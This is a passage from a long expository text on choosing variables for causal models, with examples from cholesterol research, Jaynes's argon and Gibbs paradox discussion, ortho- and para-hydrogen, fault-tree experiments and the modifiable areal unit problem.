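Spirtes and Scheines use probabilities instead of a score. In their example, each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The chance of heart disease is then 10% if the high one is HDL and 80% if it is LDL. By their figures, 61% of untreated people with a medium total have heart disease, but a treatment that produces a medium total could lead to a rate anywhere from 10% to 80%. A randomised trial of one drug would give a single rate, with no sign that another drug could give a different one. They think that, without further information, the most informative answer is the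 whole range of possible effects.

To detect the ambiguity, researchers need to compare treatments that change the total by the same amount in different ways. If the rates under two treatments were 10% and 80%, 20 people on each would be enough to show the difference. If the rates were 10% and 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 people on each treatment for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

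Whether total cholesterol is ambiguous also depends on which effect is being studied. In another of Spirtes and Scheines's examples, a medium total gives a 30% chance of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high, so the total can be treated as a cause of heart disease. But it is still ambiguous as a cause of a second disease that depends only on HDL. At the same medium total, the probability of that disease is 90% if HDL is high and 20% if it isn't.

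Algorithms that infer causes from data usually assume that no manipulation is ambiguous. When Spirtes and Scheines drop this assumption, some answers change from "no effect" to "can't tell". *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows that badly defined variables can also make standard search methods give wrong answers.

### What later studies found about HDL

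The cholesterol example relies on older medical knowledge. People with high HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks on average, but drugs that raise it have mostly failed to prevent them. In a trial of about 15,000 people published in 2007, torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, yet more people died on the drug than on the placebo. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so the trial couldn't isolate the effect of HDL. Dalcetrapib allowed a better test of that effect, because it raised HDL by 30–40% and barely changed LDL. In a trial published in 2012, it didn't reduce heart attacks or other cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib did reduce coronary events by 9% in a 2017 trial, but it also lowered LDL, which could account for the benefit.

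Genetic studies also suggest that raising HDL doesn't lower the risk of a heart attack. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so comparing carriers and non-carriers of a variant that affects only HDL is somewhat like running a randomised trial. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant that raises HDL by about 5.5 milligrams per decilitre. Based on the usual association between HDL and heart attacks, they expected carriers to have a 13% lower risk, but carriers had about the same risk as non-carriers.

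Total cholesterol is ambiguous even if HDL has no effect. With HDL removed from the invented formula, 150 LDL and 50 HDL give a score of 25, while 120 LDL and 80 HDL give 22, although LDL and HDL add up to 200 in both cases.

LDL cholesterol may also be too coarse. It measures how much cholesterol the LDL particles carry, and two people with the same amount can have different numbers of particles. Each LDL particle contains one molecule of a protein called apolipoprotein B, as do the other main particles that deposit cholesterol in artery walls, so measuring this protein gives a count of all these particles. The 2019 European guidelines kept LDL cholesterol as the main treatment target but accepted apolipoprotein B as an alternative, especially for people with diabetes, obesity or high triglycerides (another blood fat).

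### Ideal and well-defined interventions

Many philosophers and statisticians explain what it means for one variable to affect another by imagining an ideal intervention. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) takes three conditions for such an intervention from Woodward. Suppose a researcher wants to know how bedroom temperature affects sleep.

1. The intervention takes complete control of the temperature, so that the weather no longer affects it.
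2. It affects sleep only through the temperature. A noisy heater fails this condition.
3. It is statistically independent of the other causes of sleep. A heater that only people with insomnia switch on fails this condition.

The effect of temperature on sleep is the difference in sleep between temperatures set by an intervention. The intervention doesn't have to be feasible. For example, Newton's laws imply that the Moon would raise much weaker tides if it were twice as far away, even though nobody can move it.

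Even an ideal intervention on total cholesterol would have an ambiguous effect, so Dong adds the concept of a well-defined intervention. An intervention on X is well defined for studying Y if the effect of X on Y is definite enough under ideal interventions, and if researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have. Dong doesn't think anyone can make this definition fully precise, because "definite enough" depends on the study.

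An intervention can be well defined without taking complete control of a variable, as an ideal intervention would. For example, a researcher can learn how temperature affects sleep by using a heater that adds two degrees to whatever temperature the weather produces.

Whether obesity can be treated as a cause of death is disputed. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that its effect on mortality is not well defined, because reducing obesity through exercise would change mortality by a different amount than reducing it through diet. They suggested that studies meant to guide policy should use variables such as exercise and diet instead.

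Dong replies that the difference might come from side effects of the treatments. Exercise can protect the heart without any weight loss, which breaks the second condition for an ideal intervention. Suppose, again with invented figures, that exercise prevents five deaths per thousand people and dieting prevents three, with the same weight loss. Suppose also that other studies show exercise prevents two deaths per thousand among people whose weight stays the same. If the effects simply add up and dieting has no side effects, weight loss prevents three deaths per thousand in both trials, so both give the same estimate of obesity's effect.

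Whether obesity has such a consistent effect depends on how fat tissue causes disease, which Hernán and Taubman's argument doesn't address. Dong also points out that obesity is easier to monitor than people's habits and may be more useful for forecasting a country's mortality. For a doctor choosing between a diet and an exercise programme, though, the total effect of each treatment matters more than the part due to weight loss.

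The same kind of correction wouldn't work for total cholesterol, because changing the total while holding HDL fixed means changing LDL. The researcher would then be estimating the effect of LDL instead of the effect of total cholesterol.

Race raises a different problem, because people disagree about what it is. Changing someone's race could mean changing their genes, their upbringing or their ancestry. Dong notes that there is probably no set of gene variants that identifies a race, so even a purely biological definition doesn't make clear what to change. If race depends on ancestry by definition, changing someone's race also means changing the race of their ancestors. These interventions could affect the person's life in very different ways, and Dong concludes that researchers should avoid treating race as a cause unless they can remove the ambiguity.

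The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi defends race as a cause by imagining a society with two racial groups that are alike in everything else that affects wages. If one group still earns less, he argues, race must be the reason. Dong answers that racial groups in real societies differ in many ways, so race in this simplified sense may no longer be the variable researchers care about. Some studies avoid the problem by using a narrower variable, such as the race an employer infers from a CV. Experimenters can change this variable by sending employers identical CVs under different names. That is a well-defined intervention, and it is often what a study of discrimination needs.

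The statistician Paul Holland counts something as a cause only if it could be a treatment in an experiment, such as a drug or a diet, so he would exclude both obesity and race. Dong finds this too strict because it also excludes attributes such as mass and chemical composition, whose effects scientists understand well.

A variable's effect can also depend on the circumstances. Ecosystems with more species tend to be more stable, but two ecosystems with the same number of species can differ in stability because their species interact differently. Dong suggests that biodiversity may still be a well-defined cause of stability among ecosystems with similar interactions.

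### Woodward's criteria for choosing variables

A well-defined effect is one of several criteria Woodward uses to judge a variable. The criteria below can conflict, so a model builder may have to trade some of one for more of another.

- People should be able to measure and change the variable. They can read the pressure of a gas and adjust it with a piston. An arbitrary function of the molecules' positions would usually change long before anyone could react.
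- Changing the variable should have an unambiguous effect on the target. LDL and HDL do better on this than their total.
- It should be possible to set each variable to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. The left and right counts in the four-cell box pass this test, but the total and the difference fail because each restricts the other.
- The values of a variable should exclude each other. Suppose a train can reach a station by either of two tracks. With one variable for the track, its value makes no difference to whether the train arrives. With a separate yes-or-no variable for each track, a researcher could hold "on the left track" at "no", find that the train arrives only if it is on the right track, and count the right track as a cause of the arrival. A train can't be on both tracks, so one variable is the better choice.
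- The variables should satisfy the causal Markov condition, which means that once the direct causes of a variable are known, only its own effects give any further information about it. Suppose one boiler with ten settings heats two rooms. If the log records only "on" or "off", a warm first room suggests a high setting and therefore a warm second room. The rooms then seem to influence each other when they don't.
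- The causal relationships should be stable, which means that they continue to hold when circumstances change. Opening a window cools a room in winter but can warm it in summer. The effect of the temperature of the incoming air is the same in both seasons.
- The model should need few causal links. If each of two well-insulated rooms has its own radiator, a model with one temperature per room needs two links. A model that uses the average temperature and the difference needs four, since each radiator affects both.
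- A cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. Philosophers call this proportionality, and they disagree about whether it can do the job.

### Intervening and then grouping

The test for ambiguity also has an exact mathematical form, which Paul Rubenstein and colleagues published in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Suppose there are two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one coarse. A map τ turns each detailed state into a coarse one, and a map ω translates each intervention i on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse model. The models are consistent if, for every intervention i that the researchers allow,

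$$\tau\big(P_{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) = Q_{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}.$$

P is the probability distribution over the detailed states after the intervention, and Q is the distribution over the coarse states. The left side is the result of intervening on the detailed model and then grouping the results, while the right side is the result of grouping first and then intervening on the coarse model. Testing for closure involves a similar comparison of forecasts, but without intervening on the system.

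Rubenstein and colleagues add two requirements. Every intervention on the coarse model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that someone could carry it out. And if one detailed intervention includes everything in another and sets further variables, its coarse translation must either include everything in the other's translation and set further variables, or be identical to it.

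The detailed model now contains LDL, HDL and the invented risk score, and the coarse model contains only the total and the score. Setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 in the detailed model, then grouping, gives a total of 200 and a score of 17.5. Setting them to 120 and 80 gives the same total but a score of 10. If both interventions translate as "set the total to 200", the coarse model makes the same prediction for the score in both cases, so it can't match both results.

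Whether a coarse model is consistent depends on which interventions the researchers allow. If every available treatment kept LDL at three times HDL, the formula 10 + 0.0375 × total would always give the right score. The formula would fail for a drug that changed only LDL.

In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern found this definition too permissive because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide differences between the two models. Their stricter definitions require the models to match whatever the probabilities are. They also require the grouping to determine how interventions translate. Otherwise, a researcher could translate "set LDL to 120 and HDL to 80" as "set the total to 200 and the score to 10", and the coarse model would give the right score only because the researcher had set it.

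Consistent models of the same system can have very different causal structures. Suppose two adjoining rooms exchange heat with each other and lose some to the outside. In a detailed model, each room's temperature depends on both temperatures a minute earlier, so causes come before their effects. A coarse model could record only the temperatures at which the rooms eventually settle. Each of these depends on the other, so the coarse model contains a causal loop even though the detailed one doesn't. The coarse model correctly predicts what happens if someone holds one room at 25 °C permanently, but it can't represent heating the room for five minutes.

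### How specific a cause should be

Consistency limits how coarse a variable can be, but it gives no reason to avoid unnecessary detail. Many philosophers think proportionality gives one. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon named Sophie pecks at anything red and nothing else. She sees something scarlet and pecks. The question is whether she pecked because it was scarlet or because it was red.

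Yablo's test, which *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* sets out in detail, compares each candidate cause with more specific and less specific ones. In his example, Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red objects, pecks at a scarlet one. The test selects "red" as the cause. "Scarlet" is too specific, because she would still have pecked if the object had been red but not scarlet. "Brightly coloured" is too general, because she might not have pecked if it had been brightly coloured but not red.

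Yablo concludes that the scarlet colour didn't cause the pecking at all. Woodward makes the weaker claim that "red" gives a better explanation. In his version, the states of the cause should match the states of the effect, without distinctions that make no difference to the effect.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that this doesn't favour "red". A variable needs at least two values, so "scarlet" needs an alternative. If the alternative is "not scarlet", the explanation wrongly implies that Sophie would have ignored a crimson object. But if the alternative is "cyan", scarlet and cyan match pecking and not pecking as perfectly as red and not red do.

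Franklin-Hall argues that a defender of proportionality would go too far in the other direction by requiring the variable to cover every situation in which Sophie might or might not peck. If Sophie also pecks when someone feeds her or tickles her chin, the best variable would be whether she "saw red, was fed or was tickled", which no scientist would offer as an explanation. Similarly, an ecologist explaining a fall in the number of rabbits would have to cite "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit flu, or an earthquake" rather than an increase in foxes.

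Woodward's preference for stable relationships seems to help, because the longer list depends on more background conditions. For example, Sophie needs light to see red but not to feel a tickle. Franklin-Hall shows that someone could avoid this dependence by building the conditions into the variable, as in "saw red in good light, or was tickled while awake". The result would be perfectly stable but even less informative. Franklin-Hall concludes that a further limit is needed on which variables count, based perhaps on which properties are natural or on what people can control.

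McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* answers the objection about cyan with two rules. Within the range of possibilities under discussion, a variable's values must be exclusive, so that it takes at most one of them, and exhaustive, so that it takes at least one. If the object could be any colour, scarlet and cyan are not exhaustive, because it might be beige. If it is a paint chip from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint, they are exhaustive, and it is true that Sophie wouldn't have pecked if the chip hadn't been scarlet.

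McDonald uses the same idea to defend the ordinary claim that drinking hemlock killed Socrates. Critics say proportionality makes this claim false, because eating hemlock would have killed him too. McDonald replies that people who make the claim are normally comparing drinking hemlock only with not drinking it.

These rules deal with scarlet and cyan, but they don't clearly exclude the long list, because its two values, "at least one of red, food and tickling" and "none of them", are exclusive and exhaustive. To exclude the list, the rule would also have to apply to the items within a value, so that things that can happen together, such as seeing red and being tickled, always belong to separate variables.

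Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, has a better answer to the long list. On Woodward's account, an explanation should identify the changes that would have made the outcome different. The three candidates identify different changes:

| Values of the variable | A change that would have stopped the pecking |
|---|---|
| Scarlet, cyan | Making the object cyan |
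| Red, not red | Making the object any colour other than red |
| At least one of red, food and tickling; none of them | Making sure that Sophie doesn't see red and that nobody feeds or tickles her |

The red variable covers everything that the scarlet and cyan variable does, because cyan is not red, and it covers other colours too. But the long list ("saw red, was fed or was tickled") doesn't cover everything that the red variable does. Nobody fed or tickled Sophie on this occasion, so changing the colour alone would have been enough to stop her pecking. Someone who knew only that at least one of the three things had happened couldn't tell this, since she might have pecked because of the food. Blanchard therefore holds that "red" is better than "scarlet" without having to accept that the list is better still. The list may be a good answer to a general question, such as why pigeons peck, rather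 than why one pecked on a particular occasion.

*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* proposes that a proportional cause is the coarsest variable whose values each have a definite effect on the target, however someone brings them about. Total cholesterol is too coarse by this standard, because a total of 200 can have different effects. Separate shades of red are finer than necessary, because they all have the same effect on Sophie.

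It is less clear that unnecessary detail makes an explanation worse. Blanchard reports an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober in which Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is 3, "Y is 6 because X is 3" seems no worse an explanation than "Y is 6 because X is 3 or 22". Woodward has since dropped the requirement that every change in the cause must change the effect, and no longer sees any deep reason to prefer "red or not red" to a variable with a separate value for every shade.

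## Finding a variable that has been left out

Researchers were able to discover that total cholesterol combines two substances because different diets change them by different amounts. Sometimes nobody can yet measure or change the missing variable, and a model without it passes every available test. *The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) gives an invented example of this using argon.

### Two kinds of argon

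If someone removes a partition between two samples of argon at the same temperature and pressure, nothing measurable happens. Chemists therefore assign no entropy change to the mixing, which agrees with all their measurements.

Suppose there are two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, which are identical except that only A2 dissolves in whifnium, a material nobody has discovered yet. Even if pure A1 were on the left of the partition and pure A2 on the right, nobody would know, and the mixing would look the same as any other.

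In the next century chemists discover whifnium and learn to fill one bottle with A1 and another with A2. They now count them as different gases. When two different ideal gases at the same temperature and pressure mix, the entropy rises by

$$\Delta S = -nR\,[\,f\ln f+(1-f)\ln(1-f)\,],$$

where n is the total number of moles, f is the fraction that is A1, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. For one mole in total, half of each kind, this is R ln 2, or 5.76 J/K. Yet every molecule may follow exactly the same path as in a mixing that earlier chemists said left the entropy unchanged.

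Both groups of chemists are right, because entropy depends on the block that a microstate is in. Boltzmann's formula for it is

$$S = k\log W,$$

where k is the Boltzmann constant, W is the size of the block and the logarithm is natural.

The difference comes from counting which half of the container each molecule is in. A mole has N ≈ 6 × 10²³ molecules, so there are 2ᴺ possible arrangements once the partition is gone. A chemist who knows that all the A1 started on the left and all the A2 on the right counts only one arrangement at the start. W therefore grows by a factor of 2ᴺ, and the entropy rises by k ln 2ᴺ = Nk ln 2 = R ln 2.

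A chemist who knows only that half the argon started on each side has to count every way of choosing which molecules were on the left. With four molecules, that is 6 of the 16 arrangements. With a mole, ln W is already so close to its maximum that removing the partition adds only about 28 to it. For a chemist who can tell A1 from A2, removing the partition adds 4 × 10²³.

### Getting work out of the difference

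The extra 5.76 J/K has a physical consequence, because it determines how much work someone can get from the mixing. At 300 K the maximum is 300 × 5.76 ≈ 1,730 joules, or about 1.7 kJ, enough to lift a 10-kilogram weight nearly 18 metres. Jaynes explains how to extract it:

1. Put a movable whifnium piston next to the partition, then remove the partition. A2 passes through the whifnium and spreads through the whole container, but A1 stays on its own side.
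2. A2 now presses equally on both faces of the piston, while A1 presses on only one. Let A1 push the piston slowly until it fills the container.
3. Keep the container in contact with its surroundings at 300 K. The expanding gas would otherwise cool, so heat flows in, and all of it becomes work.

This yields about 865 joules, only half the total, because A2 spread out without pushing anything. To get the other half, Jaynes adds a piston made of a second imaginary material, whafnium, which lets A1 through and blocks A2. Both pistons start at the partition. A1 pushes the whifnium to the right and A2 pushes the whafnium to the left.

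To an observer who doesn't know about the two kinds of argon, this process would appear to violate the second law of thermodynamics. The argon ends with the same temperature, pressure and energy as before, so to this observer it hasn't changed. But the surroundings have lost 1.7 kJ of heat, all of which has become work, and their entropy has fallen by 5.76 J/K. An observer who knows about A1 and A2 calculates that the argon's entropy has risen by the same amount, so the total is unchanged.

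Jaynes advises anyone who sees an apparent violation of the second law to look for an unobserved variable before announcing a discovery. The better-informed observer could be fooled too, if A2 were itself a mixture of two kinds that a third material could separate. Jaynes therefore limits the law to the claim that nobody can reliably lower entropy by manipulating only the variables they chose to describe the system. Chemists who never use whifnium can still make correct predictions while treating argon as one gas.

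### The Gibbs paradox

The mixing formula doesn't depend on how different the two gases are. Mixing half a mole of helium with half a mole of xenon increases the entropy by 5.76 J/K, and so does mixing the same amounts of two gases that are almost impossible to tell apart. But if the gases are the same, the increase is zero. This jump is another form of the Gibbs paradox.

Jaynes finds the answer in Gibbs's own work from the 1870s, and thinks later physicists overlooked it because one crucial sentence is hard to understand. The jump in entropy arises because restoring the original state means something different in each case. After two different gases have mixed, it means getting every molecule of the first gas back to the left and every molecule of the second back to the right. After a gas has mixed with more of itself, putting the partition back is enough, because every recorded variable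 then has its old value. The two cases differ in whether the description includes two amounts of gas or only one, so the jump doesn't require any abrupt change in the molecules.

Jaynes makes a similar argument about whether doubling a system doubles its entropy. Rudolf Clausius originally defined entropy using the heat that flows in and out of a closed container. The number of molecules N never changes in such a container, so his definition doesn't determine how entropy depends on N. Wolfgang Pauli noticed this and added the requirement that entropy double when the system doubles. For an ideal gas, this requirement introduces a term of −kN ln N, which for large N has essentially the same effect as dividing the number of states by N!.

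Many textbooks say instead that only quantum mechanics can justify dividing by N!. Quantum mechanics also explains why atoms come in separate kinds, with no gradual series of gases between any two.

The argon example counts against this view. A1 and A2 are different, yet chemists who treat them as the same make no errors in any experiment they can do. The classical count above treated every molecule as an individual and still gave practically no increase for a single gas, because it allowed for every choice of which molecules started on the left. Milk is also a problem for the quantum answer, since no two of its fat droplets are identical, yet nobody expects to get work from mixing two glasses of the same milk. Quantum mechanics is still needed to explain which particles really are identical and to calculate the constant in the entropy formula.

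In *Homogeneity and Identity in Thermodynamics*, Wills raises a different objection, which is to a well-known answer by the physicist Nico van Kampen. On Wills's reading, van Kampen counts two gases as different if membranes could separate them, as the whifnium piston does. Wills points out that membranes aren't part of thermodynamic theory, and that it is unclear what would play their role for a magnet, a rubber band or a black hole. Comparing the gases' equations doesn't work either, because helium and argon, treated as ideal gases, obey equations of the same form and would count as the same gas.

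By Wills's own criterion, two systems are of the same kind if combining them produces just a scaled-up version of each, with the same variables. They are of different kinds if the combined system needs a separate variable for each amount, N₁ and N₂. Argon is therefore one gas in a description that records a single amount, and two gases in a description that records A1 and A2 separately, which agrees with Jaynes. But the criterion takes the variables of the combined system as given, so it can't help anyone discover that one is missing.

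McGlynn (2025) writes in *Reminder of Jaynes' views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics* that Jaynes's arguments have had little influence on how physicists teach the subject.

### Two forms of hydrogen

Jaynes says the discovery of isotopes was almost a real case of the argon story. Hydrogen is a better example, because physicists found its missing variable after years of measurements that didn't fit their calculations.

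In 1912 the German chemist Arnold Eucken measured the heat capacity of hydrogen, the amount of heat needed to warm it by one degree. At room temperature and constant volume this is about 5/2 R per mole. The molecules' movement through space accounts for 3/2 R and their rotation for the rest. Eucken found that by about 60 K the heat capacity had fallen to 3/2 R, as though the molecules could no longer take up heat by rotating. Quantum theory explained this in outline, since molecules can rotate only with certain energies, and at low temperatures they rarely have enough to reach the next level. But for 15 years nobody could calculate a curve that matched the measurements.

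The American physicist David Dennison solved the problem in 1927. The spins of the two protons in a hydrogen molecule are parallel in ortho-hydrogen and opposite in para-hydrogen. Para molecules can occupy only the even-numbered rotational levels, and ortho molecules only the odd-numbered ones. Earlier calculations had assumed that molecules changed freely from one form to the other as the gas cooled. Dennison assumed that they hardly ever did, so cold hydrogen kept its room-temperature ratio of three ortho molecules to one para molecule. The ratio is three to one because quantum mechanics allows three states with parallel spins and one with opposite spins.

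The table gives the part of the heat capacity that comes from rotation, in units of R, calculated from the molecule's energy levels.

| Temperature | Forms change freely | Fixed 3 to 1 mixture | Pure para-hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 K | 2.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 100 K | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 150 K | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.43 |
| 200 K | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

If the forms changed freely, the heat capacity would be very high around 50 K, where Eucken found almost no contribution from rotation. The fixed mixture fits his results. At 200 K the two calculations nearly agree, so measurements made only above that temperature would probably not have revealed the problem.

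In 1929 Karl Friedrich Bonhoeffer and Paul Harteck produced almost pure para-hydrogen by passing ordinary hydrogen over charcoal at about 20 K. The charcoal speeds up the change between the ortho and para forms, and at that temperature 99.8% of the molecules end up as para. Bonhoeffer and Harteck recognised the new gas by how well it conducted heat, which depends on its heat capacity. Without a catalyst, para-hydrogen can stay almost pure for weeks after returning to room temperature. Chemists obtained nearly pure ortho-hydrogen only in the 1950s, when they separated the two forms using cold alumina, which holds ortho molecules more strongly.

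Two flasks of hydrogen can therefore have the same temperature, pressure and volume and still need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree. The mixing formula applies here too, and with f = 3/4 it gives a mixing entropy of 4.68 J/K per mole for ordinary hydrogen. Standard chemical tables omit this and the rest of the entropy from nuclear spin, which causes no trouble as long as the ratio stays at 3 to 1.

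Leaving out the ratio of ortho to para hydrogen causes trouble for anyone who stores liquid hydrogen. Freshly liquefied hydrogen is still mostly ortho, and it slowly turns into para. This releases about 530 joules per gram, while evaporating a gram takes only about 450. A well-insulated tank can therefore lose much of its contents, and temperature and pressure readings taken beforehand don't reveal the risk. Liquefaction plants use catalysts to convert the hydrogen as they cool it.

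### Signs of a missing variable

One sign of a missing variable is that systems with identical readings go on to behave differently, like the two rooms with the same air temperature but different walls. Small differences are normal because instruments are noisy. If a thermometer has a random error of 0.2 °C, two readings of the same temperature will typically differ by about 0.3 °C. But if one room is always 2 °C colder than the other an hour later, something besides noise must be responsible. The comparison has to be repeated in the same two rooms, because a single large difference could be an accident.

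A missing variable may also show up as results that change with the laboratory, the batch of material or the person doing the work. Chemists discovered argon through a difference between samples of nitrogen. In the 1890s Lord Rayleigh weighed nitrogen in a glass globe. Nitrogen from the air weighed about 2.310 grams, whichever method he used to remove the oxygen, but nitrogen made from chemical compounds weighed about 2.299 grams. The difference was half a per cent, but it was far larger than his weighing errors. William Ramsay then used hot magnesium to absorb the nitrogen from the air sample, and was left with a denser gas whose spectrum matched no known element.

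Laboratories can get different results even when they follow the same protocol. In 1999 John Crabbe and colleagues tested the same strains of mice in three laboratories, with the same equipment and procedures, and still found different results for some behaviours. In 2014 Robert Sorge and colleagues identified a variable that most protocols had ignored. They found that mice show less pain when a man, or a T-shirt a man has worn, is nearby.

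When two laboratories get different results, they can swap samples. If the difference moves with the samples, the missing variable is probably a property of the material. If it stays with the laboratories, the missing variable more likely involves the equipment, the surroundings or the staff.

A third sign is a pattern in the residuals, which are the differences between what the model predicted and what happened. If a model's predictions of a room's temperature are too low every sunny afternoon and about right at other times, the model probably needs a variable for sunlight. A modeller can look for patterns by plotting the residuals against time, the order of the measurements and anything else on record, including who took each measurement. If only noise remains, neighbouring residuals should also be unrelated. With 100 residuals, the correlation between each one and the next has a standard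 error of about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.4 is very unlikely to be chance.

A pattern in a model's residuals can come from a missing variable or a wrong equation, and the pattern doesn't show which. In the 1840s Uranus was drifting from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Astronomers found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried the same explanation for Mercury, whose orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers searched for his proposed planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the difference in 1915.

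The earlier tests can also give signs of a missing variable, such as a forecast that improves when it includes past readings, or a variable whose effect depends on how someone changes it.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

All these signs come from data. Model builders also rely on people to notice what is missing from a list of causes, and experiments suggest that people do this badly.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents in nuclear power stations and other complex systems. The experiment's tree showed why a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the method and results.

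One group of students saw a full tree with six main branches, and two other groups saw trees with only three of them. Every tree also had a branch for "all other problems". The students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Anyone who noticed the missing branches should have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The last column shows how large that category should then have been, based on the estimates of the group that saw the full tree.

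| | Battery | Starting system | Fuel | Ignition | Engine | Mischief | All other | "All other" should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree (93 people) | 26.4 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.4 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 7.8 | |
| First short tree (29 people) | 43.2 | – | 30.9 | – | 11.6 | – | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Second short tree (26 people) | – | 35.7 | – | 34.3 | – | 7.3 | 22.7 | 61.1 |

With the first short tree, "all other problems" should have gained 39 points but gained only about 6. People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43. A second study found the same result, and also found that people who saw a short tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason, so an incomplete list can make the whole system look safer.

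The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those who saw the full tree gave 6.0 to "all other problems". Those who saw the first short tree gave it 21.5 instead of the correct 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students with the same tree moved only 16%. But the mechanics still missed more than half, and their groups were small (13 and 16 people).

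Several explanations are possible. People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show. They may put a missing cause under one of the visible branches because the categories are ambiguous. Or they may trust the tree, assuming that whoever drew it included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They found that failing to think of causes was a broad problem and that ambiguity could add to it, but that trust in the tree explained none of the effect.

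Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance and then adjust too little. With equal chances, shortening the car tree from seven branches to four would raise the estimate for "all other problems" from 14% to 25%, a factor of 1.75. In the 1978 experiment, the estimate rose by a factor of 1.8 with the first short tree and 2.9 with the second, so equal chances would fit the first result better. Across five studies, they found that people who knew more about a subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible to it.

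A builder should ask people to write their own lists of causes before showing them anyone else's. Comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many causes are missing. If one person lists 12 causes, another lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are missing. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many faults their reviewers have missed. The estimate is usually too low because people tend to think of the same obvious causes, and it can't include a cause that nobody would think of, such as whifnium.

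### Why no set of tests can prove the list complete

Data can reveal an omitted variable only if that variable varies and affects the measurements under the test conditions. Natural argon would pass every test today because nobody can change its proportions of A1 and A2 and nobody has any whifnium. Hydrogen near room temperature looked like a single gas for more than a century because its two forms were almost always present in the same ratio.

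Any model may be missing a variable, however well it has predicted past experiments. Suppose a model has predicted an outcome perfectly in every experiment so far, all of them carried out with some switch off. A second model includes an extra hidden variable that affects the outcome only when the switch is on. Both models fit the data equally well, and more experiments with the switch off would not distinguish them. The builder would have to turn the switch on to tell them apart, but may not know that the switch exists.

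Repeated success is evidence that problems are rare under the same conditions. If 300 independent trials produce no anomalies, the builder can be about 95% confident that anomalies occur in fewer than 1% of such trials. This bound may not hold for trials in a colder room or with a new supplier's material.

Randomised experiments can measure some effects without a complete list of the variables that matter. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, omitted variables will be balanced between the two groups on average, including those that nobody has thought of. The experiment then gives a fair estimate of the drug's average effect on the people in it. But if an omitted variable changes how well the drug works, and is more common somewhere else, the average effect there will be different.

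It helps to record the range of conditions in which a model has passed its tests, such as temperatures, materials, places and kinds of intervention. Testing outside that range is often the best way to find a missing variable, as Eucken did when he cooled hydrogen to 60 K.

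## Checking whether a conclusion depends on the grouping

A model's result can depend partly on how its builder grouped the data, even if the model includes every variable that matters. To check for this, the builder can group the same data in other reasonable ways and repeat the analysis. Geographers have long experience of this problem because much of their data describes areas whose boundaries were drawn for other purposes, such as elections or postal delivery.

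### Regrouping Iowa's counties

In 1979 Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor published an experiment on the 99 counties of Iowa. For each county they had the Republican share of the vote in the 1968 presidential election and the percentage of residents over 65. They merged the counties into six larger areas in several ways and recalculated the correlation between the two variables each time.

| Grouping | Correlation |
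|---|---|
| 99 counties | 0.35 |
| 6 existing congressional districts | 0.27 |
| 6 districts proposed by Republicans | 0.48 |
| 6 districts proposed by Democrats | 0.63 |
| 6 functional regions | 0.71 |
| 6 types of area, from urban to rural | 0.86 |

The votes and residents are the same in every row. Openshaw and Taylor searched for extreme maps and found groupings into 12 areas with correlations from −0.97 to 0.99. With 72 areas, which leaves most counties unmerged, the correlations they found still ranged from −0.58 to 0.93.

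Maps drawn at random give less extreme results. A repeat of the experiment used the share of people over 60 and drew 1,000 random maps for each number of areas. In this data, the correlation across the 99 counties was 0.22.

| Number of areas | Lowest correlation | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.36 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 12 | −0.18 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 36 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 78 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

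Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, divides it into a scale effect, from changing the size of the areas, and a zoning effect, from moving their boundaries while keeping the number of areas about the same. In the table, the scale effect is the change in the average from row to row, and the zoning effect is the spread within a row.

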